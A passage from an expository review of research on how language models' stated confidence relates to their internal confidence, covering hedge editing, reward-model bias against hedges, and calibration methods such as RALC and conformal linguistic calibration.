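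Other distortions arise close to the output. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that push confidence ratings upwards in two models with 3 billion parameters. They focused on cases where the model rated a wrong answer highly but gave a much lower rating when the researchers substituted the right answer. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for much of the inflation. Removing fewer than 1% of the network's connections eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high numbers over low ones. Adjusting the main components also greatly reduced calibration error. But the adjustment was the same for every question, so some of the gain may have come from lowering all the ratings, much as a blanket hedge can improve calibration without separating strong answers from weak ones.

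### Hedge words, refusals and numbers

The same model can also express doubt well in one format and badly in another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about hidden objects. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If it is not in the white box, it might be in the blue one. If it is not in the red box either, it must be in the blue one. The model had to complete a sentence, answer with the option of "I don't know", or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. When the clues settled the question, the model was almost always certain, and rightly so. The table shows the results for puzzles where the clues left the question open.

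| Format | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by strengthening uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The features in the last column are 20 patterns of internal activity that the researchers had linked to words such as "might" and "could". Suppressing them cut correct hedging from 99% to zero. When the researchers instead suppressed the 20 features most associated with certainty, the model kept making assertive statements. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model is certain by default and hedges only when a few features override that default.

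Those features had almost no effect on the numerical ratings, because the model already gave "5" a probability of about 0.95 on its errors. An editor that relied on this model's numerical rating would therefore miss doubt the model could express in words. But the problem may be smaller than the 80% figure suggests. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first giving that answer, so a "5" could mean it was sure the clues were insufficient.

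### Why causal dependence and weak correlations can coexist

These experiments show that changing a model's internal state can change its stated confidence, but they don't show that ordinary ratings reflect that state accurately. In Gemma, token probabilities had a weak correlation of 0.32 with stated confidence, so someone who measured only those probabilities could miss the larger influence of the internal state after the answer. The average correlation of 0.135 across 30 open models is compatible with a similar mechanism, but nobody has traced how most of those models produce their ratings.

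The correlation weakens further when the ratings are bunched together. Strong enough steering can still move bunched ratings, so a reader may be unable to tell the model's usual levels of confidence apart even when the ratings respond clearly to steering.

The ratings are also somewhat unstable. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate the same answers under two prompts, one with the rating instructions before the question and one with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63. Ratings that vary this much between prompts are unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure.

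The evidence about models' internal states comes from open models, since researchers cannot alter the hidden states of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro through a chat interface. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the studies show only that ratings predict later behavior. Most of the questions also had short answers, often a name or a letter. A paragraph about the treaty might contain a firm date, a doubtful signatory and a wrong location, and an editor could not tell which of them to hedge from an overall assessment given after the last sentence.

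## Edits made without a confidence signal

An editor without a measure of the first model's internal confidence must choose hedges by a fixed rule or from the text. If the rule adds the same hedge to every answer, readers cannot use it to tell which answers the model is confident in. An editor that reads the text can do better, because it can partly recognize difficult questions and the model may already have hedged in useful places. Removing hedges can do more damage than adding them, since it can erase distinctions the model made.

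### The argument for separation

The argument that such edits separate stated confidence from internal confidence runs as follows:

- The editor receives only the question and the finished answer.
- Its choice of hedge can therefore depend on the model's internal confidence only through the question and the answer.
- A hedge that is the same for every answer does not depend even on those, so it carries no information about any single answer.
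- Questions and answers reveal little about internal confidence, so even a carefully chosen hedge carries little.

The reasoning rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It states that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. If S is the model's internal confidence, Q the question, T the text of the answer and H the editor's hedge, then:

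I(S; H) ≤ I(S; Q, T)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 50 had a sample agreement of 0.9 and 50 had 0.5. Wording that always distinguishes the two groups carries 1 bit of information about each answer's group, while "probably" added to every answer carries none.

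The argument is conclusive for a blanket hedge. For an editor that reads the text, the inequality rules out much less than it seems to, because it sets only an upper limit, and that limit is high. Anyone who could run the first model again on the same question could measure how often its samples agree with A. The question and answer therefore determine that rate, provided the editor also sees any documents or instructions the model received. An outside editor is limited because it doesn't have the first model and must guess how that model would behave.

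Whether questions and answers reveal little therefore depends on how well editors can guess from them, which only experiments can settle. Even moderately good guesses provide some information. Suppose an editor assigns answers to the right group 80% of the time and hedges those it thinks are weaker. Each answer's hedge, or lack of one, then carries 0.28 bits about which group it belongs to. If the editor's mistakes are unrelated to which answers are right, 58% of the hedged answers and 82% of the unhedged ones will be right. With perfect sorting, the figures would be 50% and 90%.

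### Standard caveats and word filters

An edit loses information only when it gives the same wording to answers that were previously worded differently, so some crude edits do less harm than others.

If a company prints "This answer may contain mistakes" under everything its chatbot produces, users learn that the system is sometimes wrong, but not which claims to check. The caveat also leaves the model's own wording unchanged, so "I think the answer is A" still expresses less confidence than "The answer is D."

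A filter that adds "perhaps" only to sentences without a hedge does more harm, because in most models the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. By contrast, a filter that replaced every "I think" with "definitely" and left plain assertions alone would lose no information, since a reader who knew the rule could still pick out the weaker answers. Readers who didn't know the rule would mistake those answers for the stronger ones.

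Some caveats depend on the subject, such as advice to see a doctor after every medical answer. This caveat reflects internal confidence only if the model is less sure about medicine than about other subjects, and it is the same whether or not the model is sure of a particular medical answer. It may still be sensible, because the harm a medical error can cause is a good reason for caution however confident the model is.

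These edits change only the tone of an answer, because they are made after it is generated. A hedge that comes before the answer can change the answer itself. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues added phrases to trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete them. GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". An instruction to hedge may therefore affect accuracy as well as tone.

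### Guessing confidence from the text

Ghosh and colleagues' word classifier could partly predict from the question alone whether a model's sampled answers would vary. Other studies have tested whether an outsider can predict that an answer is right, which is a related but different task.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. This suggests that Llama had no special information about its own correctness, but Llama answered 78.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model.

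Their stronger evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on the graded answers of eight different models. Given a question and Llama 3 70B's answer, this small model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with only 0.584 for Llama's own P(True) scores. For Qwen3 32B, whose answers were not in the training data, the small model's AUROC was 0.877 and Qwen's own P(True) reached 0.861. The small model did better when given the whole answer than when given only the chosen option, which suggests that explanations and phrasing also carry information about whether an answer is right.

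A model's hidden states sometimes give better information than an outsider's about whether it will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well. But models of similar size tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and the pairs in this study agreed about 80% of the time on factual ones. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states predicted its correctness better, by about 5%. The researchers found no such advantage in mathematics.

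This selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because any sign that the second model knows the answer is now misleading. Even so, the result shows that an outside editor is likely to miss what a particular model knows. The editor can guess that dates of minor treaties are hard, but not that this model has learned one of them well.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built a text-reading predictor in *Pinocchio* for newer systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They trained it on about 32,000 graded answers from seven models. On new questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. Some of the predictor's success came from recognizing which benchmarks were hard, and its AUROC within each of the 20 benchmarks averaged 0.793. It also received labels naming the model and the benchmark, and its overall AUROC fell to 0.813 without them.

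Difficulty did not fully explain the predictor's performance, however. The predictor still scored 0.805 with the question blanked out. Hayes and colleagues also compared answers to the same question on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The predictor could not use difficulty in this comparison, but it still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726.

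An editor that uses a predictor of whether an answer is right would add informative hedges without needing a confidence signal when it edits. These hedges would express the predictor's estimate rather than the confidence of the model that wrote the answer, so they could improve calibration while reducing faithfulness. They would still follow that model's confidence to some extent, because questions that models get wrong also tend to produce inconsistent answers.

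### Rewriting by a second model

A second model can also convey the first model's confidence without estimating it, by preserving the hedges already in the text. If the first model writes "I think the answer is A" and the second rewrites this as "It's probably A", the new hedge has the same basis as the old one, so the rewrite doesn't further separate the stated confidence from what the first model knows. However, language models often change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it, at least when the text was written by people.

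In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without labels showing which was the original. The table shows how often the two versions differed in judged certainty.

| Task | Rewrites that changed certainty, across five models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
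| Rewrite it as a newspaper report | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

These figures count slight changes as well as clear ones, and people often disagree about slight changes. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did. It also found changes in 23.9% of news versions written by people, well below the rate for any of the models, although the human writers worked under different conditions.

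Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For the question of separation, this direction matters less than whether the edits preserve differences in certainty between sentences. Four of the five models made the least certain scientific sentences more certain in 50% to 75% of rewrites, and made the most certain ones less certain in 20% to 50%. Both changes bring firm and tentative claims closer together. Some of this is unavoidable when an editor makes mistakes, since the most certain sentences can hardly become more certain, but it still makes the claims harder for readers to tell apart.

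Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. With these instructions, the share of outputs that changed the level of certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. Increases in certainty became about as common as decreases, so the average would have shown almost no bias, although about two in five rewrites still changed how certain the claim sounded.

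The new wording could express a different level of confidence from the original author's, and it did not seem to reflect the second model's opinion either. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim and found almost no relationship between belief and the change in certainty.

Repeated editing can distort stated certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

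Longer medical texts show a similar problem. In Du, Lu and Qu (2026), *Possible or Definite?*, three models summarized clinical notes for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When the models kept a diagnosis or finding, they preserved its level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases, they dropped the qualifying words and stated it as definite, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the preservation rate to 56% to 63% for summaries, but only to 43% to 48% for patient versions.

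Over a third of the labels mark confident denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these rates do not describe hedges alone. The labels came from an automatic process that was right 82% of the time in a manual check. But failing to recognize hedges does not seem to be the main cause. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time.

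Both studies used text written by people whose hedges presumably reflected real doubts. A language model's hedges are often less informative, so a careless rewrite of its answer may lose less information.

### Deleting hedges

A company may delete hedges to shorten answers or make its chatbot sound confident. The better the original hedges separated reliable answers from unreliable ones, the more information the reader loses.

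In the earlier example of 100 answers, 5 of the 50 firmer answers and 25 of the 50 weaker ones are wrong, for a total of 30. If the model has put "I think" in 40 answers and a reader has time to check 40, the reader checks the hedged ones. If an edit deletes the hedges, all 100 answers look alike, so the reader picks 40 at random and finds 12 errors on average.

| Which 40 answers the model hedged | Right when hedged | Right when unhedged | Errors found with hedges | Errors found after deletion |
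|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 weaker | 50% | 83% | 20 | 12 |
| 30 weaker, 10 firmer | 60% | 77% | 16 | 12 |
| 20 weaker, 20 firmer | 70% | 70% | 12 | 12 |

In the top row, deleting the hedges makes the reader miss 8 of the 20 errors that the hedges would have exposed. In the bottom row, the reader loses nothing, because the hedges were as common on firm answers as on weak ones. Accuracy equals sample agreement in this example, so the same percentages also show how much information the reader loses about the model's internal confidence. Deletion makes the answers sound more certain in all three cases, even when it removes no information about which to doubt.

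In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models. Most of the prompts asked the models to express certainty. Answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% expected from guessing. Deleting both kinds of phrase would have hidden the 21-percentage-point difference. But the figures combine all nine models, and two of the smaller ones hedged more than they expressed certainty. Part of the difference may therefore come from weaker models hedging more than stronger ones, which would not help someone using a single chatbot.

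Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that their hedges ranged from perfectly matching correctness to being inversely related to it. If a model hedges mostly on right answers, deleting the hedges would help a reader who takes them at face value. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless a prompt or further training improves them. But deleting poorly calibrated hedges can still remove useful information. If a model used "possibly" for answers that are right 80% of the time and plain assertions for answers that are right 95% of the time, deleting "possibly" would hide that difference from readers.

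Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of edits more directly. They removed hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" from the answers, and in a separate test added them, then ran their predictor again.

| Version of the answers | AUROC | Change in average predicted chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8633 | – |
| Hedges stripped | 0.8642 | +0.0002 |
| Hedges inserted | 0.8573 | −0.056 |

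Stripping the hedges made almost no difference, so they gave the predictor little information beyond the rest of the text. The hedges may have been uninformative or rare, or they may have repeated information elsewhere in the answer. Inserting hedges lowered the predictor's estimates by about 6 percentage points on average but barely changed its ranking of the answers, much as one would expect from a blanket hedge.

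The result may not carry over to people. The predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers what wrong answers tend to look like, but someone who asks a chatbot for a treaty date may have little to go on except "I think". The experiment also doesn't measure whether editing separates stated confidence from what the model knows. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the wording before and after the edit with how often the first model's sampled answers agree.

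### Why raters and reward models favor deletion

Part of the pressure to remove hedges comes from the people and programs that judge answers. In several datasets of human choices between pairs of texts, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than texts with expressions of certainty.

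Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. Differences in accuracy could also explain at least part of the data. Hedged answers may be wrong more often, as they were in the multiple-choice test, and raters may have rejected them for that reason.

This explanation cannot account for what Zhou and colleagues found in a reward model trained on such choices. They gave it questions about capital cities followed only by the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", so it had no answer to judge as right or wrong. On average, it gave plain openings a score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. They also found that GPT and Llama 2 models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF and the reverse afterwards.

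Newer reward models have the same tendency. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one from the 2024 study and one that led a public ranking. They compared "The answer is A" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is A". A reward model that can identify the right answer should score the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored the plain version higher even when the answer was wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

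Such a bias can remove hedges even if nobody sets out to delete them. Some systems produce several drafts and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. If one draft reads "I think the answer is A" and another "The answer is B", the second may win because it has no hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar problem in language models acting as judges. Hedges and expressions of certainty affected the verdicts of every judge tested, though more capable judges were generally more robust.

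Developers sometimes penalize hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for training a model to write image captions, with a word filter built into it. The filter counts expressions such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be", allows a certain number depending on the caption's length, and reduces the reward for any excess:

adjusted reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The penalty is meant to address a reasonable concern that the model will hedge everything to avoid being wrong. But the number of hedges allowed depends on the length of the caption, not the clarity of the image, so the penalty for "possibly a dog" is the same whether the photograph is blurred or sharp.

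Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias inside the reward model instead. They found the direction in its hidden states that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. All five models then penalized hedges less. The corrected models scored plain wording higher on questions where they could already identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. If a system used one of these models to choose between drafts, whether it kept a hedge would depend on what the reward model knew about the treaty, which may differ from what the answering model knew.

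## Edits driven by a confidence signal

An editor that is given a measure of the model's internal confidence can hedge more when that confidence is low. Typically, a program measures the confidence, corrects the figure using questions with known answers, looks up a hedge that readers take to mean about that level of confidence, and has a language model work the hedge into the answer. It may then check how confident the new wording sounds. The correction is optional, but without it the wording matches the model's confidence rather than how often its answers are correct.

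### Matching the model or matching the truth

Without a correction, the editor bases each hedge directly on sample agreement. The minor treaty's 0.6 becomes a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%, and the unanimous answer about the famous treaty stays unhedged. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes a similar rewriting stage that uses confidence scores a specially trained model reports for its own sentences.

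A correcting editor also needs a record of how accurate the model has been. Suppose answers with an agreement of 0.6 have been right 40% of the time and unanimous answers 80% of the time.

| Editor | Minor treaty (A in 6 of 10 runs) | Famous treaty (D in 10 of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Maps agreement straight to a hedge | 60%: "The answer is probably A." | 100%: "The answer is D." |
| Corrects for past accuracy first | 40%: "The answer is possibly A." | 80%: "The answer is very likely D." |

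The second editor understates the model's confidence in both dates by design, because the model is overconfident. But its hedges still depend on that confidence. They rank the two answers in the same order, and a reader who knew the correction could recover the original counts. Average faithfulness would not reveal this dependence, since a filter that wrote "80% sure" on both answers would get the same score of 0.8.

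When the model's confidence does not predict its accuracy, a corrected hedge no longer depends on that confidence. If the model were right 60% of the time whether or not its samples agreed, a correcting editor would write "60% sure" about both treaties, while straight mapping would still show that the model is more confident in one date.

### How Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration works

Yeh and colleagues built a correcting editor called Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC). They tested it on five open models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters, using questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a supplied passage) and TruthfulQA.

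The model first answers each question 20 times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. RALC edits the first answer in the largest group. It represents confidence in that answer as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger sum α + β, called the concentration, makes the curve narrower. Yeh and colleagues tried three signals:

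- **Semantic uncertainty:** α is the number of answers in the largest group and β is the number outside it. If 12 of 20 answers give year A, the result is Beta(12, 8), with a mean of 0.6. Despite its name, this signal is closer to sample agreement than to semantic entropy.
- **Token probability:** the program fits the curve to the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the largest group.
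- **Linguistic confidence:** three small language models each rate the answer's wording three times. This signal measures how confident the answer already sounds, so it can reflect internal confidence only as far as the original wording did.

The correction uses Platt scaling, which adjusts the mean μ with a logistic curve:

corrected μ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b))

Yeh and colleagues chose w and b using right and wrong answers from the first 30% of each dataset and tested the editor on the other 70%. They left the concentration unchanged.

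RALC uses a lexicon of hedges that runs from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". A language model put each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could verify, such as "The neighbour is home." The same three small models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge, which are summarized as a Beta distribution. For each answer, the program shortlists the 30 hedges whose means are nearest to the corrected mean, then keeps the five whose full distributions match most closely. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rewrites the answer, guided by these five hedges.

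### Faithfulness Divergence

Yeh and colleagues' main new measure, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), compares wording with the truth rather than with the model's internal confidence. It treats the Beta distribution as what readers believe before they learn whether the answer is right. A right answer then adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β. FD measures how far the belief has to move:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated belief ‖ original belief)

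The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When readers' belief in answer A is Beta(12, 8), FD is 0.33 if A is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. When their belief is Beta(19, 1), these values are 0.03 and 7.96. Multiplying by the concentration makes a confident error count for more when readers agree on how confident the wording sounds.

FD has a weakness that affects how to read the results. When the concentration is high, FD is approximately (1 − μ) / 2μ for a right answer and μ / 2(1 − μ) for a wrong one. If μ equals the true accuracy, the average is:

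μ × (1 − μ) / 2μ + (1 − μ) × μ / 2(1 − μ) = (1 − μ) / 2 + μ / 2 = 0.5

This holds for any μ, so perfectly calibrated hedges score about 0.5 whether or not they separate strong answers from weak ones. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 90% of the strong answers and 50% of the weak ones are right. With a concentration of 20, different hedges would score as follows.

| Confidence expressed (firmer / weaker answers) | Average FD |
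|---|---|
| 95% / 95% | 2.41 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.47 |
| 70% / 70% | 0.48 |
| 60% / 60% | 0.45 |

A blanket hedge of 60% scores better on FD than hedges that give the exact accuracy of each group. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that FD is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability does not always give the best average score, and they recommend using it alongside calibration measures. But ECE has the same weakness with blanket hedges, so a separate test of resolution is needed.

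### Results by signal

RALC reduced both FD and ECE on average with every signal. The figures below are mean reductions across the five models ± the standard deviation between models. The three small raters judged the wording before and after the edit.

| Signal | Measure | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic confidence | FD | 11.4 ± 19.2% | 62.0 ± 2.3% | 60.5 ± 4.6% |
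| Token probability | FD | 10.2 ± 23.2% | 64.9 ± 2.4% | 64.6 ± 3.0% |
| Semantic uncertainty | FD | 21.6 ± 13.9% | 66.0 ± 4.1% | 66.1 ± 2.9% |
| Linguistic confidence | ECE | 38.1 ± 8.0% | 43.4 ± 1.8% | 39.6 ± 0.9% |
| Token probability | ECE | 46.8 ± 8.7% | 50.6 ± 1.0% | 42.3 ± 2.3% |
| Semantic uncertainty | ECE | 49.8 ± 8.7% | 58.7 ± 3.8% | 45.0 ± 3.1% |

The largest reductions in FD, at 66%, are smaller than a blanket hedge could achieve. FD on SQuAD 2.0 averaged about 1.85 before editing. Adding the same hedge to every answer, stating the average accuracy, would reduce FD by 73%, to about 0.5.

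The original answers were less overconfident on MMLU, where they sounded 78% confident on average and 72% were right, than on SQuAD 2.0, where the figures were 84% and 56%. Editing worsened the FD of GPT-OSS-20B, which had started with the lowest FD on MMLU. Its FD rose from 0.58 to 1.12 with linguistic confidence as the signal and to 1.33 with token probability.

AUROC is a better test of whether the new hedges were in the right places, because a blanket hedge scores 0.5.

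| Wording | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.610 |
| Model prompted to hedge | 0.565 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| RALC, linguistic confidence | 0.533 | 0.488 | 0.600 |
| RALC, token probability | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.630 |
| RALC, semantic uncertainty | 0.636 | 0.588 | 0.664 |

When RALC used linguistic confidence as its signal, it cut FD on SQuAD 2.0 by 62%, but AUROC stayed at chance, so nearly all of that gain must have come from making the answers sound less certain in general. When it used semantic uncertainty, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the original wording did on all three benchmarks.

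### Comparisons with simpler methods

Prompting a model to hedge usually changed little. On SQuAD 2.0, it reduced the average ECE from 0.316 to 0.311, while RALC with semantic uncertainty reduced it to 0.131. This comparison favors RALC because RALC's correction was trained on graded answers and the prompt was not. AUROC is a fairer measure, since lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount does not improve it. On AUROC, RALC beat prompting on all three benchmarks when it used semantic uncertainty, but on none when it used linguistic confidence.

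Yeh and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B without the lexicon, giving it the corrected distribution as two numbers, such as α = 8 and β = 12, and letting it choose the hedges. It preserved the content of the answers about as well as it did with the lexicon, but FD and ECE were higher and the wording followed the signal much less closely. A model can apparently use hedges from a list more reliably than it can translate a probability into words.

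With the lexicon, the rank correlation between the corrected signal and the confidence of the final wording was above 0.9 for every signal. Platt scaling with a positive w does not change the order of the answers, so if the correlation is similar within each model and dataset, the wording followed the order of the original sample counts just as closely. This is the most direct evidence that an outside edit can make stated confidence follow internal confidence, even though the correction increases the difference between their values.

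### Losses at each step

The confidence measure may be poor. Before any editing, semantic uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on each benchmark. Hayes and colleagues found that several sampling-based measures stayed near chance on hard reasoning problems, even when the samples came from the model under test, and that drawing more samples did not help. The same measures worked as expected on easier questions with short answers. A measure that fails in this way can still describe how firmly the model holds its answers, so the failure is a bigger problem for a correcting editor than for one that chooses hedges directly from the agreement among samples.

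The correction can also blur differences between confidence scores. The logistic formula cannot handle a confidence of exactly 1, so for a unanimous answer Yeh and colleagues set β to one millionth instead of zero. Taken literally, this puts unanimous answers far from all the others on the formula's scale. A correction that turned 12 of 20 into 40% and 20 of 20 into 80% would turn 19 of 20 into only 47%. Histogram binning, which looks up the past accuracy of similar scores, avoids this problem and performed about as well with this signal.

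Hedge words are coarser than probabilities, but they lose little precision when agreement is measured from only 20 samples. If the true agreement is 0.6, the measured figure has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11, so a phrase that covers everything from 50% to 70% is about as precise as the measurement. A lexicon also avoids relying on the model's own use of hedges, which Liu and Cohan found to be inconsistent between tasks. Matching whole curves may add little, because the concentration of a hedge's curve reflects how much raters agree about the phrase, while for semantic uncertainty it is always 20, the number of samples.

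The rewriting model may change more than the hedge. Yeh and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that gives a full score if one text implies the other and half if it neither implies nor contradicts it. But "The answer is possibly A" does not imply "The answer is A", so an edit that changes only the hedge can get the same half score as one that drops a detail.

Yeh and colleagues also did not test the edited answers on people. The three models that judged the finished wording had also rated the lexicon, so any misreading they share would affect both and go unnoticed. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, but their prompt included reference ratings from the same paper, which may have raised the correlation. Hedges can also affect how language models score a text. In *Style over Substance?* (2026),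 a study of automated peer review, adding hedges to confidently worded text lowered the scores from all three reviewing models. Human trials, such as the one in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), test more directly whether hedges help readers.

Editing with the best signal, semantic uncertainty, takes 22 model calls where an ordinary chatbot makes one: 20 to generate answers, one to group them and one to rewrite an answer. Yeh and colleagues list this as a limitation. Linguistic confidence could work from a single answer, but it was the least informative signal.

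### Replacing one hedge with another

An editor can skip sampling if the model already hedges. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) used the model's own phrase as the signal and learned which phrases to replace. Like Yeh and colleagues, they represented each phrase by a distribution. They calculated how much each possible replacement would change the calibration error. They then chose replacements using optimal transport, a method for finding the lowest-penalty way to turn one distribution into another, without greatly changing how often each phrase appears overall. The resulting rule might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

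They applied the method to radiologists as well as language models. They used 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports and treated the more detailed CT scan as the truth. For edema, a build-up of fluid, the recommended edit was for radiologists to replace "present" and "likely" with "may".

Remapping helped language models more when their phrases were badly calibrated to begin with. On TruthfulQA, it reduced ECE from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o, from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.28 to 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On science questions, it helped only Gemini, because the other two already had an ECE of 0.07 or less. All three models' Brier scores on TruthfulQA fell to 0.21. Stating each model's average accuracy on every question would have scored between 0.22 and 0.23, so the remapped phrases contained little information about whether a given answer was correct.

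Remapping, like other edits made from the text alone, cannot add information about the model's confidence, and it loses some when it merges two phrases. Changing a random 30% of the uses of "likely" gives different wording to answers that the model had treated alike. Wang and colleagues chose settings that minimize such splitting. Yeh and colleagues add that a word-by-word method ignores how several hedges in a sentence combine.

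### Making the answer less specific

An editor can also make a claim vaguer instead of hedging it. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) do this by widening a claim until it covers enough of the model's sampled answers. Suppose A is 1854, B is 1856 and C is 1871. "The treaty dates from the mid-1850s" is consistent with nine of the ten answers, so its sample agreement is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for "1854". The editor can then assert it plainly with little loss of faithfulness. This method finds a claim in which the model is more confident, rather than lowering the stated confidence to match the model's. The famous treaty keeps its exact year because all ten answers agree.

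Jiang and colleagues took 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o grouped them, started with the most common answer and added others in order of similarity. For the date of Brexit, if it started with 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more common, because nearby years are easier to describe together. GPT-4o then wrote a claim that covered the chosen answers and excluded the rest. It often ignored false answers unless the prompt presented them as the beliefs of someone who might be mistaken. Without that precaution, the edit would have reflected what GPT-4o knew as well as what Llama believed.

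Like RALC, the method includes a correction based on known answers. A statistical test on half of the questions determines how many of the samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. With high probability, this guarantees the average accuracy over similar questions, though not the accuracy of any single answer. Accuracy on the other half stayed within the guaranteed range.

One question asked where Pepi Litman was born. "Kiev" was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. When its answers were vague enough, Llama was right more often than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2% on the same benchmark but had to give exact answers. On these hard questions, the method also produced a higher share of right answers than letting the model abstain when its samples disagreed. As accuracy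 rose, the answers scored steadily lower on a measure of informativeness.

To avoid taking 100 samples each time, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama on about 3,800 examples to do the rewriting itself. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, the model was asked for more certainty about the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, and gave only the year. Asked for still more certainty, it wrote that the date was "not a typical or common birthdate", which is almost useless and may not be true.

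Vague wording also hides the model's best guess and its uncertainty, both of which a hedge would show. A reader of "the mid-1850s" can't tell that the model favored 1854 or that it was unsure, since people also give approximate dates for brevity. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which adjusts the precision of each claim in a longer answer, warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting how much detail the answers keep as well as how many claims are supported. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) cautions that models may give coarser answers, or abstain more often, on people and places underrepresented in their data.

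## Training a model to hedge

An editor such as RALC needs 20 sampled answers for every question a user asks. A developer can instead do the sampling or marking once, during training, so that the model writes suitable hedges in a single pass. The training target, which is the confidence level that training treats as correct for each answer, then largely determines what those hedges depend on.

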